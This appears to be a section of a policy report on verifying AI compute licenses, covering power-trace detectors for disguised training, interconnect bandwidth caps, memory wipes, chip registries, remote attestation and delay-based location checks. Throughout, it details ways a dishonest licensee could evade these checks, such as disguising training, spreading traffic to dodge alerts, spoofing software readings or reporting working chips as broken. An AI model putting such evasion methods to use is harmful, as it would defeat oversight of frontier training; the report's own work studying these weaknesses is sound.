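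All of this is simulated. The model of training comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), by Ko and Zhu, who based it on published measurements. In their model, computing fills 55 to 80 percent of each cycle. The false-alarm rate depends directly on the model of inference, which Kimpson and colleagues built themselves and have not compared with measured power traces.

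Some real runs would also fall outside the detector's range. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured power swings that repeat at intervals from one second to tens of seconds. The detector covers only intervals up to about 3.3 seconds. A verifier could include slower swings by analyzing longer stretches of data.

The size of the hidden run also matters. In most of the simulations, the main training run accounts for 90 percent of the AI equipment's peak power. Kimpson and colleagues also tried shares as low as 20 percent and still detected every run. But a run of 10^25 FLOP over 90 days needs only 3.2 percent of the example fleet, far below the smallest share they tested.

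Meters closer to the chips would help. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Its main switchboards carry up to about 3 megawatts each, and the panels that feed the racks carry up to 197.5 kilowatts each. At 700 watts per chip, the 3,215 chips would draw about 2.3 megawatts, which would be most of one switchboard's load if they were all behind it, but only a small part of the fleet's 70 megawatts. Metering every panel in the fleet would take at least 355 meters.

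Equipment that protects the grid could remove the signal. Racks built to the EasyRider design contain energy storage, so the power they draw from the grid changes gradually over tens of seconds instead of suddenly dropping by 80 percent. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage large enough to flatten the load. They suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, which here would mean putting it inside the rack.

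### What concealment costs

Disguising a training run makes it slower or less effective. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their four disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary training of the same model. In the facility simulation, the disguises that best hid a run from the detector let the chips process as much text per hour as before, but the model learned less from it. In small training tests, Kimpson and colleagues needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same result with one form of disguise, and 267 percent more with another.

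For the example fleet, these costs translate into more chips for a 90-day run equivalent to an undisguised run of 10^25 FLOP.

| Run | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| No disguise | 3,215 |
| 28% loss of speed | about 4,500 |
| 69% loss of speed | about 10,500 |
| 93% more computation | about 6,200 |
| 267% more computation | about 11,800 |

The disguise with the 93 percent overhead was also the harder one to detect, hiding up to 73 percent of five-minute recordings. The detector still caught 44 percent of such runs within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a full day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent for the whole day. But about one run in eight produced so little evidence that more days of monitoring would not have helped. Within six hours, the detector caught every run that used the disguise with the 267 percent overhead.

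The overhead of these disguises may be lower in a large run. Kimpson and colleagues trained a model of only 30 million weights, about a ten-thousandth the size of the earlier 400-billion-weight example. When they adjusted the training settings to suit the disguise with the 93 percent overhead, that figure fell to 81 percent. For the other disguise, they used a formula to predict an overhead of 53 to 184 percent, depending on how much a run benefits from larger batches of text.

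Rahman and Tajdari argue that concealment would be uneconomic at frontier scale. That is plausible for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Over 90 days, such a run would need about 62,000 of the example fleet's chips with the more efficient of the two simulated disguises, and more chips than the fleet has with the other. But a run of 10^25 FLOP would fit in 12 percent of the fleet even at the highest overhead in the table, and a licensee with spare chips might well accept that.

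The extra computation needed for a disguise also makes the run harder to hide from compute accounting, so a detector can be useful even if it often misses the disguise. At the overheads measured in these studies, the licensee would have to give a false explanation for at least 4.5 percent of the fleet's time, rather than 3.2 percent.

### False alarms across 100,000 chips

At a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent, testing 100,000 compliant chips once would flag about 3,060 of them. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 inspected chips per inspector per year, following up on those flags would take three inspectors about a year. Testing a new reading every 30 seconds would produce about 3,060 more false alarms each time.

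The monitor Kimpson tested raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. One alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, but at that rate a fleet of 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

Now suppose the licensee is training on 3,215 chips. A single reading would flag about 3,180 of them, along with about 2,960 chips doing permitted work. The verifier would see roughly 6,140 alarms, compared with the 3,060 expected from a compliant fleet. It can attribute the extra alarms to training only if it knows the false-positive rate for this particular fleet. If the licensee's permitted work triggered false alarms twice as often as Rahman and Tajdari's test workloads did, a compliant fleet would produce about 6,140 alarms too.

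Repeated readings can greatly reduce errors. A verifier could take 20 readings of each chip and investigate only chips flagged at least six times. If errors are independent between readings, only about two compliant chips in 100,000 would be investigated. A chip using the hardest disguise to detect, which the detector flags in 43 percent of readings, would still have a 92 percent chance of being investigated.

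Errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because a detector tends to misclassify the same work each time. If 5 percent of the fleet spent its time reading prompts, a verifier using the detector that classified all prompt reading as training would flag the same 5,000 chips on every check. Missed detections also cluster by run. In the facility simulation, the detector caught some disguised runs in nearly every five-minute recording and others in only a few percent.

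A standard formula shows how quickly this limits the gain. If any two readings of a chip have a correlation of r, then n readings are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones when the verifier averages them. With a correlation of 0.3, 20 readings are worth about three. Even an unlimited number would be worth only 1/0.3, or 3.3. To learn more, the verifier has to change something: use a different kind of sensor, wait until the chip is doing other work, or rerun the job that the licensee declared for that time.

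Kimpson and colleagues' test combines readings so that the verifier can stop whenever it has enough evidence. It turns each five-minute score into a number that averages no more than 1 at a site without a large training run, multiplies these numbers, and raises an alarm if the product passes 1,000. If the scores are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms. But a real site may run the same unusual job for weeks, in which case the scores would not be independent and the guarantee would not hold. With 355 panel meters, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 per meter would give about a 30 percent chance of at least one false alarm in the fleet.

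Some alarms will come from training that the license allows. The license bans only frontier-scale training, and fine-tuning models or training small ones produces the same physical signs. Other permitted work can also resemble training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that trained no model but had a regular cycle, and each detection method they tried flagged all five at least 97 percent of the time.

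A detector therefore can't establish whether a run has passed 10^25 FLOP, but it can narrow the search by showing which chips appear to be training and for how long. The verifier can then compare those chips and hours with the declared training jobs and add up the computation.

### What the verifier has to trust

The three kinds of sensor differ most in how a dishonest licensee could interfere with them.

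| Sensor | What the verifier must be able to rely on | What the example fleet would need |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in chip readings | The licensee can't alter or replay the readings or replace the monitoring software | Protected readings from all 100,000 chips |
| Probe on a chip's power cable | The verifier's own probe and the seals protecting it | 100,000 probes and access to every server |
| Meter on a panel or switchboard | The verifier's own meter, and wiring that leaves no way around it | Hundreds of meters at panel level, and inspection of the wiring |

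Built-in readings are the cheapest to collect but also the easiest to fake, because software under the licensee's control normally handles them. That software could report figures from a non-training job while the chip trains. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the hardware protects and signs the readings. Where that protection is missing, they point to the timed puzzles in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, though these also run on the licensee's machines.

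An external probe does not rely on the licensee's software. But, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, the verifier needs physical access to the chips and probably a permanent presence on site, which a foreign licensee may resist more than it would a software update. The verifier also has to measure all the power a chip draws. Kimpson's probe measured the chip's separate power cable but missed the current the chip drew through its slot in the server.

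Using two kinds of sensor makes deception harder. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer with one of their chips into a smart plug and compared the plug's readings with the chip's own. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under several of the disguises, because the main processor was working hard to shape the chip's behavior. The smart plug registered this extra load, which did not appear in the chip's readings.

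### When a quiet detector counts as evidence

The verifier would expect a month without alarms from a compliant licensee, but would also see one if prohibited training took place on chips without sensors or if the sensors had stopped working properly.

Chips without sensors leave the same kind of gap as chips exempt from sampling. If 2,000 of the example fleet's chips had no sensors, the lack of an alarm from the rest would be little evidence against a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, but much better evidence against one of 10^26. Meter outages also leave a gap, since chips can train while a meter is offline for repairs.

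A faulty detector can be hard to recognize. Kimpson compared a working monitor with one that was too tolerant because its recordings of permitted work were incomplete. Neither raised an alarm during declared inference on the test day. The working monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, and the faulty one caught none.

A verifier can tell a working monitor from a faulty one with a positive control, which means having the chip do some training and checking that the alarm goes off. When Kimpson tested one of each on ordinary training, the working monitor flagged 100 percent of it and the faulty one flagged 0.17 percent. If a monitor passes 59 independent controls in a row, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 95 percent of the kind of training used in those controls.

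The result applies only to training like that in the controls. In another of Kimpson's tests, a monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training after it could no longer detect the hardest hidden run. The verifier therefore needs controls that resemble the permitted work as closely as a disguised run would. It should also keep the timing of the controls secret, so that the licensee can't restore a disabled sensor just before each one.

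Doubt about whether a detector is working can matter more than its measured performance. Suppose the verifier starts with a 20 percent suspicion of cheating and uses a detector that catches 87 percent of hidden runs. If the detector is certain to be working, a day without an alarm lowers the suspicion to about 3 percent. If there is a 30 percent chance that a cheating licensee has disabled it unnoticed, the suspicion falls only to about 9 percent.

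## Limiting chips so that they cannot take part in large training runs

A licensing government can avoid having to recognize every disguised form of training by making the chips unsuitable for large runs and then checking that they stay that way. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues proposed doing this with a "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to one another and no easy way to join other groups. Scher and Thiergart developed the idea into the capped pods of 128 chips described earlier. This kind of cap on the data that groups of chips may exchange is called an interconnect limit.

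A pod of 128 H100-class chips can do about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days at 40 percent utilization. It would need more than six years to reach 10^25 FLOP. A prohibited run therefore has to combine many pods, and the cap is meant to make that impractical.

### Why training needs far more bandwidth

In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the text. After every batch, each group sends its proposed changes to the model, one number per weight, and receives the average across all groups. During inference, the groups have nothing to exchange because each answer depends only on its own request.

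The difference is enormous. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate it for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights:

- In training, the changes take up 2 bytes per weight, or 1.34 trillion bytes, and the same amount comes back. If a step lasts 10 seconds, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, which they round to 10^11.
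- In inference, a rack of 72 chips handles at most about 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At 2 bytes per token, that is 1.4 million bytes per second, or roughly 10^6.

A cheater would instead use low-communication training, which lets each pod take many steps alone before sharing an update. The pods can also compress their updates. Scher and Thiergart estimated the effect for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Ordinary training on pods of 128 chips needs 131 GB per second in each direction. Scher and Thiergart assumed that pods could share updates a hundredth as often, with each update a hundredth of the size, which reduces the requirement to 13.1 MB per second.

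The evidence for those two factors comes from much smaller experiments. One team trained a model of 150 million weights with 500 steps between exchanges and little loss of quality. Another compressed updates 117-fold, but only in fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart call their adjustment rough and a large source of error.

Serving Llama to users is estimated to take about 85 KB per second per pod, so the proposed cap is 125 KB per second in each direction. That would slow the low-communication training run about a hundredfold.

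They also considered a cheater who splits the model itself across pods, with a few layers in each. The pods send each other intermediate results for every token instead of updates for every weight. With 128 pods, a cap of 125 KB per second would let through about 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised that to 1,250 tokens per second, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

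### What a hundredfold slowdown achieves

Sarbakysh and Moskvin don't regard longer training as a major concern, because a reasonable cap would slow a run by a factor of roughly 100. Whether that is enough depends on the size of the fleet and the limit in the license. The example fleet could do 10^26 FLOP in 29 days without a cap, but would need more than eight years if slowed by a factor of 105. With the same slowdown, 10^25 FLOP would take about ten months instead of just under three days.

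That run would also leave the chips free most of the time. While an update crosses the slow link, a pod with enough memory could keep serving customers, although their traffic would compete with the update for bandwidth. Nobody has shown that low-communication training works across the nearly 800 pods this run would need, but a licensee with 100,000 chips and a limit of 10^25 would still have a reason to try it.

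A tighter cap would help. Scher and Thiergart allow 17 bits per token for inference, and they think compression could bring this below one bit. If so, the verifier could cut the cap by a factor of 17, and the run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 14 years. But compression that works for text does little for pictures, which are usually compressed already.

### Four chips on two servers

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a working version of the limit and published their results in July 2026. They used two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, joined by one Ethernet link. A monitoring program on each server counted the data the server sent and received.

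Training traffic between the servers averaged 1 to 3 GB per second for both a conventional model of 8 billion weights and a smaller one that uses only part of its weights for each token. Text inference averaged about 10 kB per second. Image generation came closest to the limit, with bursts of around 700 kB per second at one request every two seconds. Video generation needed less bandwidth because the chips spent longer computing between transfers.

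They propose a hard cap of 1 MB per second for this setup. In their prototype, the software raised an alert when traffic passed that rate or when more than 2 GB crossed the link in an hour. To simulate cheating, they trained the 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, a low-communication training method, and let the servers exchange updates only every 500 steps. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to roughly 100 GB, but the monitor still flagged the run because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second.

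However, an operator could avoid both alerts by spreading the same 100 GB evenly over more than 50 hours. Under a hard cap of 1 MB per second, transferring the ordinary run's 10 TB would take 116 days, but transferring the DiLoCo run's 100 GB would take only 28 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their bypass attempt as naive and call for testing the system against more serious attacks.

They also acknowledge other weaknesses in the prototype. The operator controls the software that measures the traffic, which makes the readings "trivially spoofable". The program samples every 15 seconds and monitors only the connections used in the experiment, whereas a real server has others, such as its management network. The models are small enough to fit on one or two chips, while a large inference service may spread one model over dozens.

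Scher and Thiergart's cap would cause problems even for an honest licensee, because copying Llama into a pod would take about 75 days. They suggest occasionally opening a fast connection, such as every 48 hours, but pods could also use it to exchange training updates. Llama's training completed a step every 6.2 seconds, so pods would go about 28,000 steps between exchanges, far more than the 500 in the experiments. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer arrangement, in which a server the verifier trusts checks the weights before sending them into the pod. The fast connection could also be one-way, since loading a model only requires sending data into the pod, while training across pods requires sending data both ways.

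### Training that needs little bandwidth

Capped pods can still generate attempts for reinforcement learning and send them out as ordinary text. However, they need the improved weights to generate the next round of attempts, and the cap slows the delivery of those weights. At 125 KB per second, an update compressed to 8.1 GB would take 18 hours to arrive. Partial-weight training shortens the wait by making the update smaller. LoRA, a common version, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. If those came to 1 GB, a pod could receive them in a little over two hours.

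A licensee could therefore run reinforcement learning under the cap if it tolerated weights that were hours or days old. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both methods for future work and warn that the cap may not work against either.

### Hardware limiters and larger pods

A separate device can cap bandwidth regardless of what software the licensee runs. The engineering firm Amodo Design built a prototype in 2026 using DPUs, programmable processors that handle a server's network traffic. The prototype limits bandwidth for each tray, the unit in a rack that holds a few chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that it succeeded, but give no measurements. The limit holds only as long as the licensee can't reprogram the DPU or run a cable around it.

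Limiting traffic should be easier than recording it. In Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing*, a DPU fingerprinted at most about 162 gigabits per second on a 400-gigabit link, so network taps would need other hardware to keep up with the full 400 gigabits per second.

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a more elaborate system, which the company has designed but not yet built. Each pod is a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. The cap is 1 gigabit per second. A router sends each request to a randomly chosen pod so that a cheater can't easily direct data from one pod to another.

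| Proposal | Group of chips | Cap per group | Cap per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 KB per second | 1 KB per second |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 MB per second | 500 KB per second |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GB200s | 125 MB per second | 1.7 MB per second |

Lucid can afford a looser cap because it is trying to stop a different kind of run. Its example is a model of 60 trillion weights, ten times the size it assumes for current frontier models. Training that model takes about 480 TB of memory, and a pod has 30.5 TB, so the model has to span at least 16 pods. Each token's intermediate results then cross from pod to pod 30 times, in pieces of about 32 KB, and the random router finds a pod holding the right part of the model only one time in 16. Without the restrictions, each pod could process 12,000 tokens per second. The traffic needed to keep up that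 speed, divided by the cap, gives the slowdown:

12,000 × 30 × 32,768 × 16 / 125,000,000 ≈ 1,500.

Compressing the intermediate results fourfold would reduce the slowdown to about 370, and Lucid gives 350 as its conservative minimum. Lucid generated the analysis behind these figures with Anthropic's Claude. The figures also depend on who assigns pods to routers. If the operator can put all the pods holding one part of the model behind the same router, random routing no longer hinders it, and the slowdown could be as low as 25. Lucid wants an auditor to shuffle the assignments regularly.

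For a license with a limit of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, the relevant model would be much smaller. By the accounting Lucid cites, training a model with 400 billion weights takes up to 6.4 TB of memory, which fits in a single pod. Lucid says its estimates don't cover such models, though it expects the cap and router to prevent efficient training across several pods.

Scher and Thiergart's estimate suggests that Lucid's bandwidth cap would not keep pods out of a large training run. Adjusted for the faster chips, their low-communication run would need about 74 MB per second per pod, well under the cap. The random router would do little to stop this, since every pod needs the same averaged update. One of these pods could also do 10^25 FLOP in about 13 months without using the link. A verifier enforcing a FLOP limit would need a much lower bandwidth cap and, as chips get faster, smaller pods.

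### Wiping memory

A cap limits how fast data moves but not how much accumulates. A licensee could send a new model into a pod a little at a time, or let the pod train by itself for months. Regular memory wipes limit the time available for either, because each wipe erases everything the licensee has not yet sent out and the pod restarts from approved weights.

With a cap of 125 KB per second and a wipe every day, a pod can receive at most 10.8 GB and send at most 10.8 GB between wipes. That is too little for the 800 GB of weights in a 400-billion-weight model, though a compressed update or a LoRA add-on might fit. Under Lucid's cap, the daily limit would be 10.8 TB in each direction, so daily wipes would achieve very little.

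The verifier also needs proof that the wipe happened, and the machine's own report is no use if the licensee controls its software. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* (2026) tests a method called proof of secure erasure:

1. The verifier sends a short random number, the seed.
2. The machine uses the seed to calculate enough data to fill its memory, overwriting what was there.
3. The verifier asks for the contents of randomly chosen locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.

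Each value depends on many others, so a machine that keeps something else in its memory can't quickly recalculate the missing data. Amodo's test processor could do about 40,900 of the necessary calculations in a millisecond, but the design requires a cheater to do at least 65,536. The company used a different calculation for the AI chip's memory so that neither processor could help the other cheat.

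If a cheater preserves 1 percent of the memory, about 300 random requests give the verifier a 95 percent chance of catching the cheater. If the cheater preserves only 0.01 percent, the verifier needs about 30,000 requests for the same chance. In a pod with Lucid's 13.5 TB of fast chip memory, 0.01 percent is 1.35 GB, enough for the LoRA add-on above.

Amodo first wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory in a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer, along with an attached drive. It then measured the calculations on a server with H200 chips and used those measurements to estimate that a GB200 tray would take 43 minutes to wipe, not counting disks. The company corrected its original results, which had left out part of the security requirement. A daily 43-minute wipe would use about 3 percent of the licensee's chip time, plus the time to reload the model.

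Disks are much slower. Amodo's 1 TB drive started near its advertised speed but averaged only 160 MiB per second over the full write, which took about an hour and a half. A GB200 system with 15 TB of storage could take more than 24 hours. The company is looking into writing to several disks at once and keeping storage outside the trays.

All memory that can exchange data must also be wiped at the same time, or the licensee could move a hidden model from one machine to the next. Some memory can't be wiped, because it holds the operating system, drivers and keys. Amodo thinks it can keep this memory below 1 GiB, but network switches also have memory, and Amodo has not worked out how to wipe it.

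### Keeping memory and processors occupied

Between wipes, the verifier can use the same sort of challenge to check that little memory is free for anything undeclared. Cankaya includes this "memory pinging" as an optional addition to network taps. The licensee declares what each chip's memory should hold and fills the rest with data the verifier can predict. A chip that answers random requests promptly and correctly probably has no room for a second model.

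A check of memory contents could be effective against training, which needs more memory than inference. A model of 400 billion weights needs 0.8 TB of memory to serve, at 2 bytes per weight, and up to 6.4 TB to train. If the verifier could account for all but 1 TB of a pod's memory, training that model there would be very difficult. But an inference system also stores constantly changing temporary data for every conversation. The verifier would have to predict this data or leave the memory that holds it out of the check.

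Proof of work shows that a chip had little computing capacity to spare. The licensee has each chip solve problems that take a known amount of computation, and returns the answers. The problems would have to use the capacity that text generation leaves idle, without slowing the service. The electricity they use would serve no other purpose.

The proof has to cover almost all of the fleet's computing capacity. If inference and filler together account for 95 percent of the example fleet's top speed, the remaining 5 percent still amounts to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. A bandwidth cap makes that remainder harder to use, because it is spread across hundreds of pods. No one appears to have demonstrated either kind of occupancy proof on a large inference service.

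### Limiting what goes into each answer

Reuter and colleagues proposed in 2026 to restrict the computation itself, so that every output can be reproduced from a small input and a small amount of computation, using code and weights that the licensee fixed in advance. They call such a workload compartmentalized. The verifier would check compliance by recomputing a random sample of outputs.

A very long prompt of one million tokens takes up about 2 MB, while training on a trillion tokens would need 2 TB of input, a million times as much. A cheater could try to disguise each training step as a separate request, but each step also depends on the weights and working values left by the previous one. For a model with 400 billion weights, these take up to 6.4 TB, about three million times the size of the prompt. If a pod secretly kept them between requests, the verifier couldn't reproduce its outputs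 from the declared input.

The verifier would check only three sizes and a match, so it would not have to decide whether a program counts as training, which is hard when the licensee can obscure its code. But a match alone doesn't rule out a forged declaration, so Baker and colleagues would also use compute accounting for inference to limit the computation available for forgeries.

This approach has the same difficulty with reinforcement learning. If the licensee generates attempts with an approved model, each attempt is reproducible and has a short input. But the licensee must load new weights after each round of training, which reveals the run. The license could therefore limit how often the licensee may change its approved weights and require the licensee to explain where new weights came from.

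### Showing that the limit held on every link

With a cap in place, the verifier no longer has to classify what each chip is doing. It has to show that each pod contains the declared chips, that all its connections pass through a limiter, and that the limiter worked the whole time. Scher and Thiergart rate this as highly feasible and think it would take less than two years to develop. Inspectors and security cameras could check most of the wiring, but hidden transmitters would be harder to rule out. Lucid Computing proposes locked server enclosures, spot checks and measures against wireless links.

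A single overlooked 400-gigabit cable can carry about 50 GB per second. In an hour, it can move as much data as the cap of 125 KB per second would allow in 46 years.

Inspectors can look for such cables by sampling pods, as they would sample chips. The example fleet has about 782 pods. The calculation below gives the sample needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one joined pod, assuming that cheaters join just enough pods at 40 percent utilization and that an inspection always reveals an illicit link.

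| Prohibited run | Pods joined | Pods to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 252 | 8 |
| 10^25 FLOP in 90 days | 26 | about 84 |
| 10^25 FLOP in a year | 7 | about 271 |

A licensee could unplug the cables before inspectors arrive and reconnect them afterward, so seals or cameras are needed to cover the time between inspections.

Limiters will also fail or go offline for maintenance, and the verifier can treat those hours as unaccounted compute. If every limiter in the example fleet failed for a day, the chips could do 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP at 40 percent utilization, so three such days in a year would allow a run of 10^25 FLOP. An outage in a single pod matters far less, because the limiters on the other pods still prevent them from joining it in a large training run. The licensee should therefore service its limiters one at a time and disconnect each pod from the network while its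 limiter is off.

The restriction limits what an honest licensee can do. The licensee can still train small models inside a pod, but permitted training that needs several pods would require a separate cluster, where the verifier would have to rely on records and detectors. Under Lucid's design, a model that searches the web or runs code would also have to do so through machines outside its pod. Image services might need a higher bandwidth cap, since Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured 700 KB per second on one small server, more than five times what Scher and Thiergart would allow a pod of 128 chips.

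## Proving which chips exist, where they are and what state they are in

Inspectors who check a capped pod need to know which chips belong in it. Random sampling and compute accounting depend on the same list, and neither covers a chip missing from it. A licensee that left 1,000 chips off the list could use them for a year-long training run of 10^25 FLOP. An accurate inventory establishes how many chips the other checks must cover, but it is not by itself evidence about training.

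### Following a chip from the factory to its destruction

The verifier should start from the chipmaker's records, because the licensee doesn't produce them. Fewer than 20 facilities fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. They propose a registry in which operators tell a central regulator which chips they own and where those chips are, and they think a government could set one up in less than a year. Keeping it accurate is harder, because every change in a chip's status requires a new entry.

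| Step | Evidence for the registry | How a chip can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Chipmaker's serial numbers and the export filing | The filing lists servers, and nobody records which chips are inside |
| Delivery | Receipt matched to serial numbers | A distributor diverts part of the shipment, and the buyer signs for all of it |
| Installation | Rack position and a first signed reply from the chip | The licensee lists chips as installed that never left their crates |
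| Resale | Matching entries from seller and buyer | The seller deletes the chip, and the buyer never adds it |
| Repair | Dated removal and a receipt from the repair shop | The chip returns to a different site or under a new board number |
| Failure | Test by the chipmaker | The licensee reports a working chip as broken |
| Destruction | Witnessed record | The licensee destroys a replica or another dead chip instead |

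The registry has to link each chip's own identity to its board, server and rack, rather than rely on server labels alone. The example fleet fills 12,500 eight-chip servers, and a technician can swap the boards in a server without changing its label.

Honest recording mistakes also accumulate as chips change hands. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and that smugglers can exploit each transaction. If clerks fail to record half a percent of the chips at each of these four handovers, the registry loses track of about 2,000 out of 100,000 without any smuggling.

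CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, 2026) recommends making a single entity responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several changes of owner. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties. Otherwise, each seller may know only its own customer.

License conditions already cover some of these steps. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes licenses that require buyers to document downstream users and restrict resale, but warns that chips can be diverted after import and that shell companies can hide who benefits. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities hid tracking devices in server shipments they considered likely to be diverted. A tracker can show where a crate went, but someone still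 has to confirm for the registry which chips came out of it.

### Proving that a chip is broken or in storage

A chip in a warehouse has no power, so it can't respond to checks over a network. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, relays a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to mainland China, six times as many chips as the example fleet holds. A licensee's claim that chips are in storage is therefore plausible even for large numbers of chips, but a verifier still needs evidence for it.

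Suppose a licensee reports in January that it has put 1,500 chips in a warehouse, and inspectors find all 1,500 there at the end of March. This shows that the chips were there that day, but they could have been used for training until the week before. To cover the whole period, inspectors have to come at the start, power up a few chips to confirm their identity, and close the crates with numbered seals that are hard to copy. If the seals are intact in March, the chips were not used in between. The verifier still has to treat the chips as available for training on the days before the crates were sealed.

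Broken chips are harder to identify, because a chip that won't start can't prove its identity. Inspectors then have to rely on physical markings, which counterfeiters can copy. The chipmaker is better placed to identify a dead chip, since it has the factory records and the test equipment. If only the circuit that proves a chip's identity fails, or the licensee disables that circuit, the chip might still be able to train.

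A licensee could gain spare chips by reporting working ones as failed and keeping them when the replacements arrive. At the rate in the study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, 0.45 percent a year, the example fleet would need about 450 replacements annually. A licensee that reported twice as many failures would have 900 spare working chips after two years, more than the 793 it needs for a year-long run of 10^25 FLOP. To prevent this, the chipmaker can refuse to send a replacement until the old chip arrives and passes an identity check.

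Some owners will want to destroy failed chips instead of returning them. An inspector can check the markings, watch the shredding and have the registry retire the chip's cryptographic key. If anyone later uses that key to sign a message, the destruction record was false or somebody has copied the key.

### What a signed reply proves

Remote attestation lets a verifier check a chip's identity without visiting it. Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a private key, a secret number that stays in the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check a signature made with the private one, but can't produce such a signature. A check works like this:

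1. The verifier sends the chip a random number, the challenge.
2. The chip combines that number with hashes of its firmware and security settings, and signs the result with its private key.
3. The verifier checks the signature against the public key that the chipmaker has certified for that chip.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

The number is new each time, so the licensee can't replay an old reply. Each chip also has its own key, so one chip can't answer for two entries in the registry as long as the keys stay secret.

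*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) explains that existing attestation technology can show, for example, whether a device is a genuine Nvidia product and whether its owner has installed current security patches. Confidential computing, a related feature, creates a protected area inside the chip and lets outsiders verify which code runs there. A licensee could use it to show that a chip was running an approved inference program, but would have to keep the chip in that mode the whole time. An attestation reply covers only the chip's state when it signs, so with ordinary attestation a chip could answer a challenge every hour and train for the rest of the time.

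If 98,500 of 100,000 listed chips reply, the verifier knows that 98,500 keys are present and connected, but not who uses them, what the chips ran earlier or what other hardware is nearby.

A missing reply is even less informative. The chip may be off, broken, in a crate or behind a faulty switch. It may also be training at full speed in a cluster with no outside connection, since training doesn't require the internet. Only other evidence, such as an intact seal or power meter readings, can show that a chip that didn't reply was idle.

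The verifier can at least filter out brief interruptions by repeating the challenge on different days. Suppose a healthy chip has a 1 percent chance of missing a challenge because it is restarting or under maintenance. In a fleet of 100,000, about 1,000 chips would miss the first challenge. If interruptions are independent, the verifier would expect almost no healthy chip to miss that challenge and two repeats, so any chip that does needs an explanation.

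The verifier can't use replies from chips to find one that was never listed, because it doesn't know to ask for that chip and the licensee won't volunteer it. Building the registry from the chipmaker's list of keys reduces this problem, since the list includes the chips sold to the licensee, even those the licensee doesn't declare. That doesn't help with chips from another maker or chips that reached the licensee through someone else's order.

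### Using the delay to find the chip

Attestation can also give a rough location. Satellite positioning works badly here because the signals are too weak to get through data-center walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The leading proposal is to time the signed reply. A trusted computer at a known address, called a landmark server, sends the challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Light covers 300 kilometers per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that takes t milliseconds can't have come from more than

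150 × t kilometers

away. Suppose a landmark server in Singapore challenges a chip that should be in southern Malaysia and gets an answer in 3 milliseconds. The chip is within 450 kilometers. It can't be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

The licensee can make a nearby chip look distant by delaying its reply. Because signals can't travel faster than light, making a distant chip look near would require a copy of the chip's key close to the landmark. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), therefore describes the method as much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake.

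In practice the circle's radius is larger than the chip's true distance, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and cables rarely run straight. A chip 300 kilometers away at the end of a 450-kilometer cable would take 4.5 milliseconds to answer, so the verifier could conclude only that it is within 675 kilometers. If the chip also needs 5 milliseconds to sign the reply, and the verifier can't tell how much of the delay is signing, the radius grows by another 750 kilometers. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical analysis, reports that CSET's design for a global system needs between 39 and 500 landmark servers.

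The method can fail in several ways:

- The possible area may straddle a border. A 450-kilometer circle around Hanoi includes the Chinese city of Nanning. R Street warns that smugglers could deliberately put chips where the estimate is ambiguous.
- A slow reply may come from a distant chip or a congested network. Attackers could also overload the landmark servers or manipulate network delays.
- Some data centers have no outside connection for security reasons, so their chips can't answer at all.
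- Not every chip under export control has the protected area that produces the signatures.
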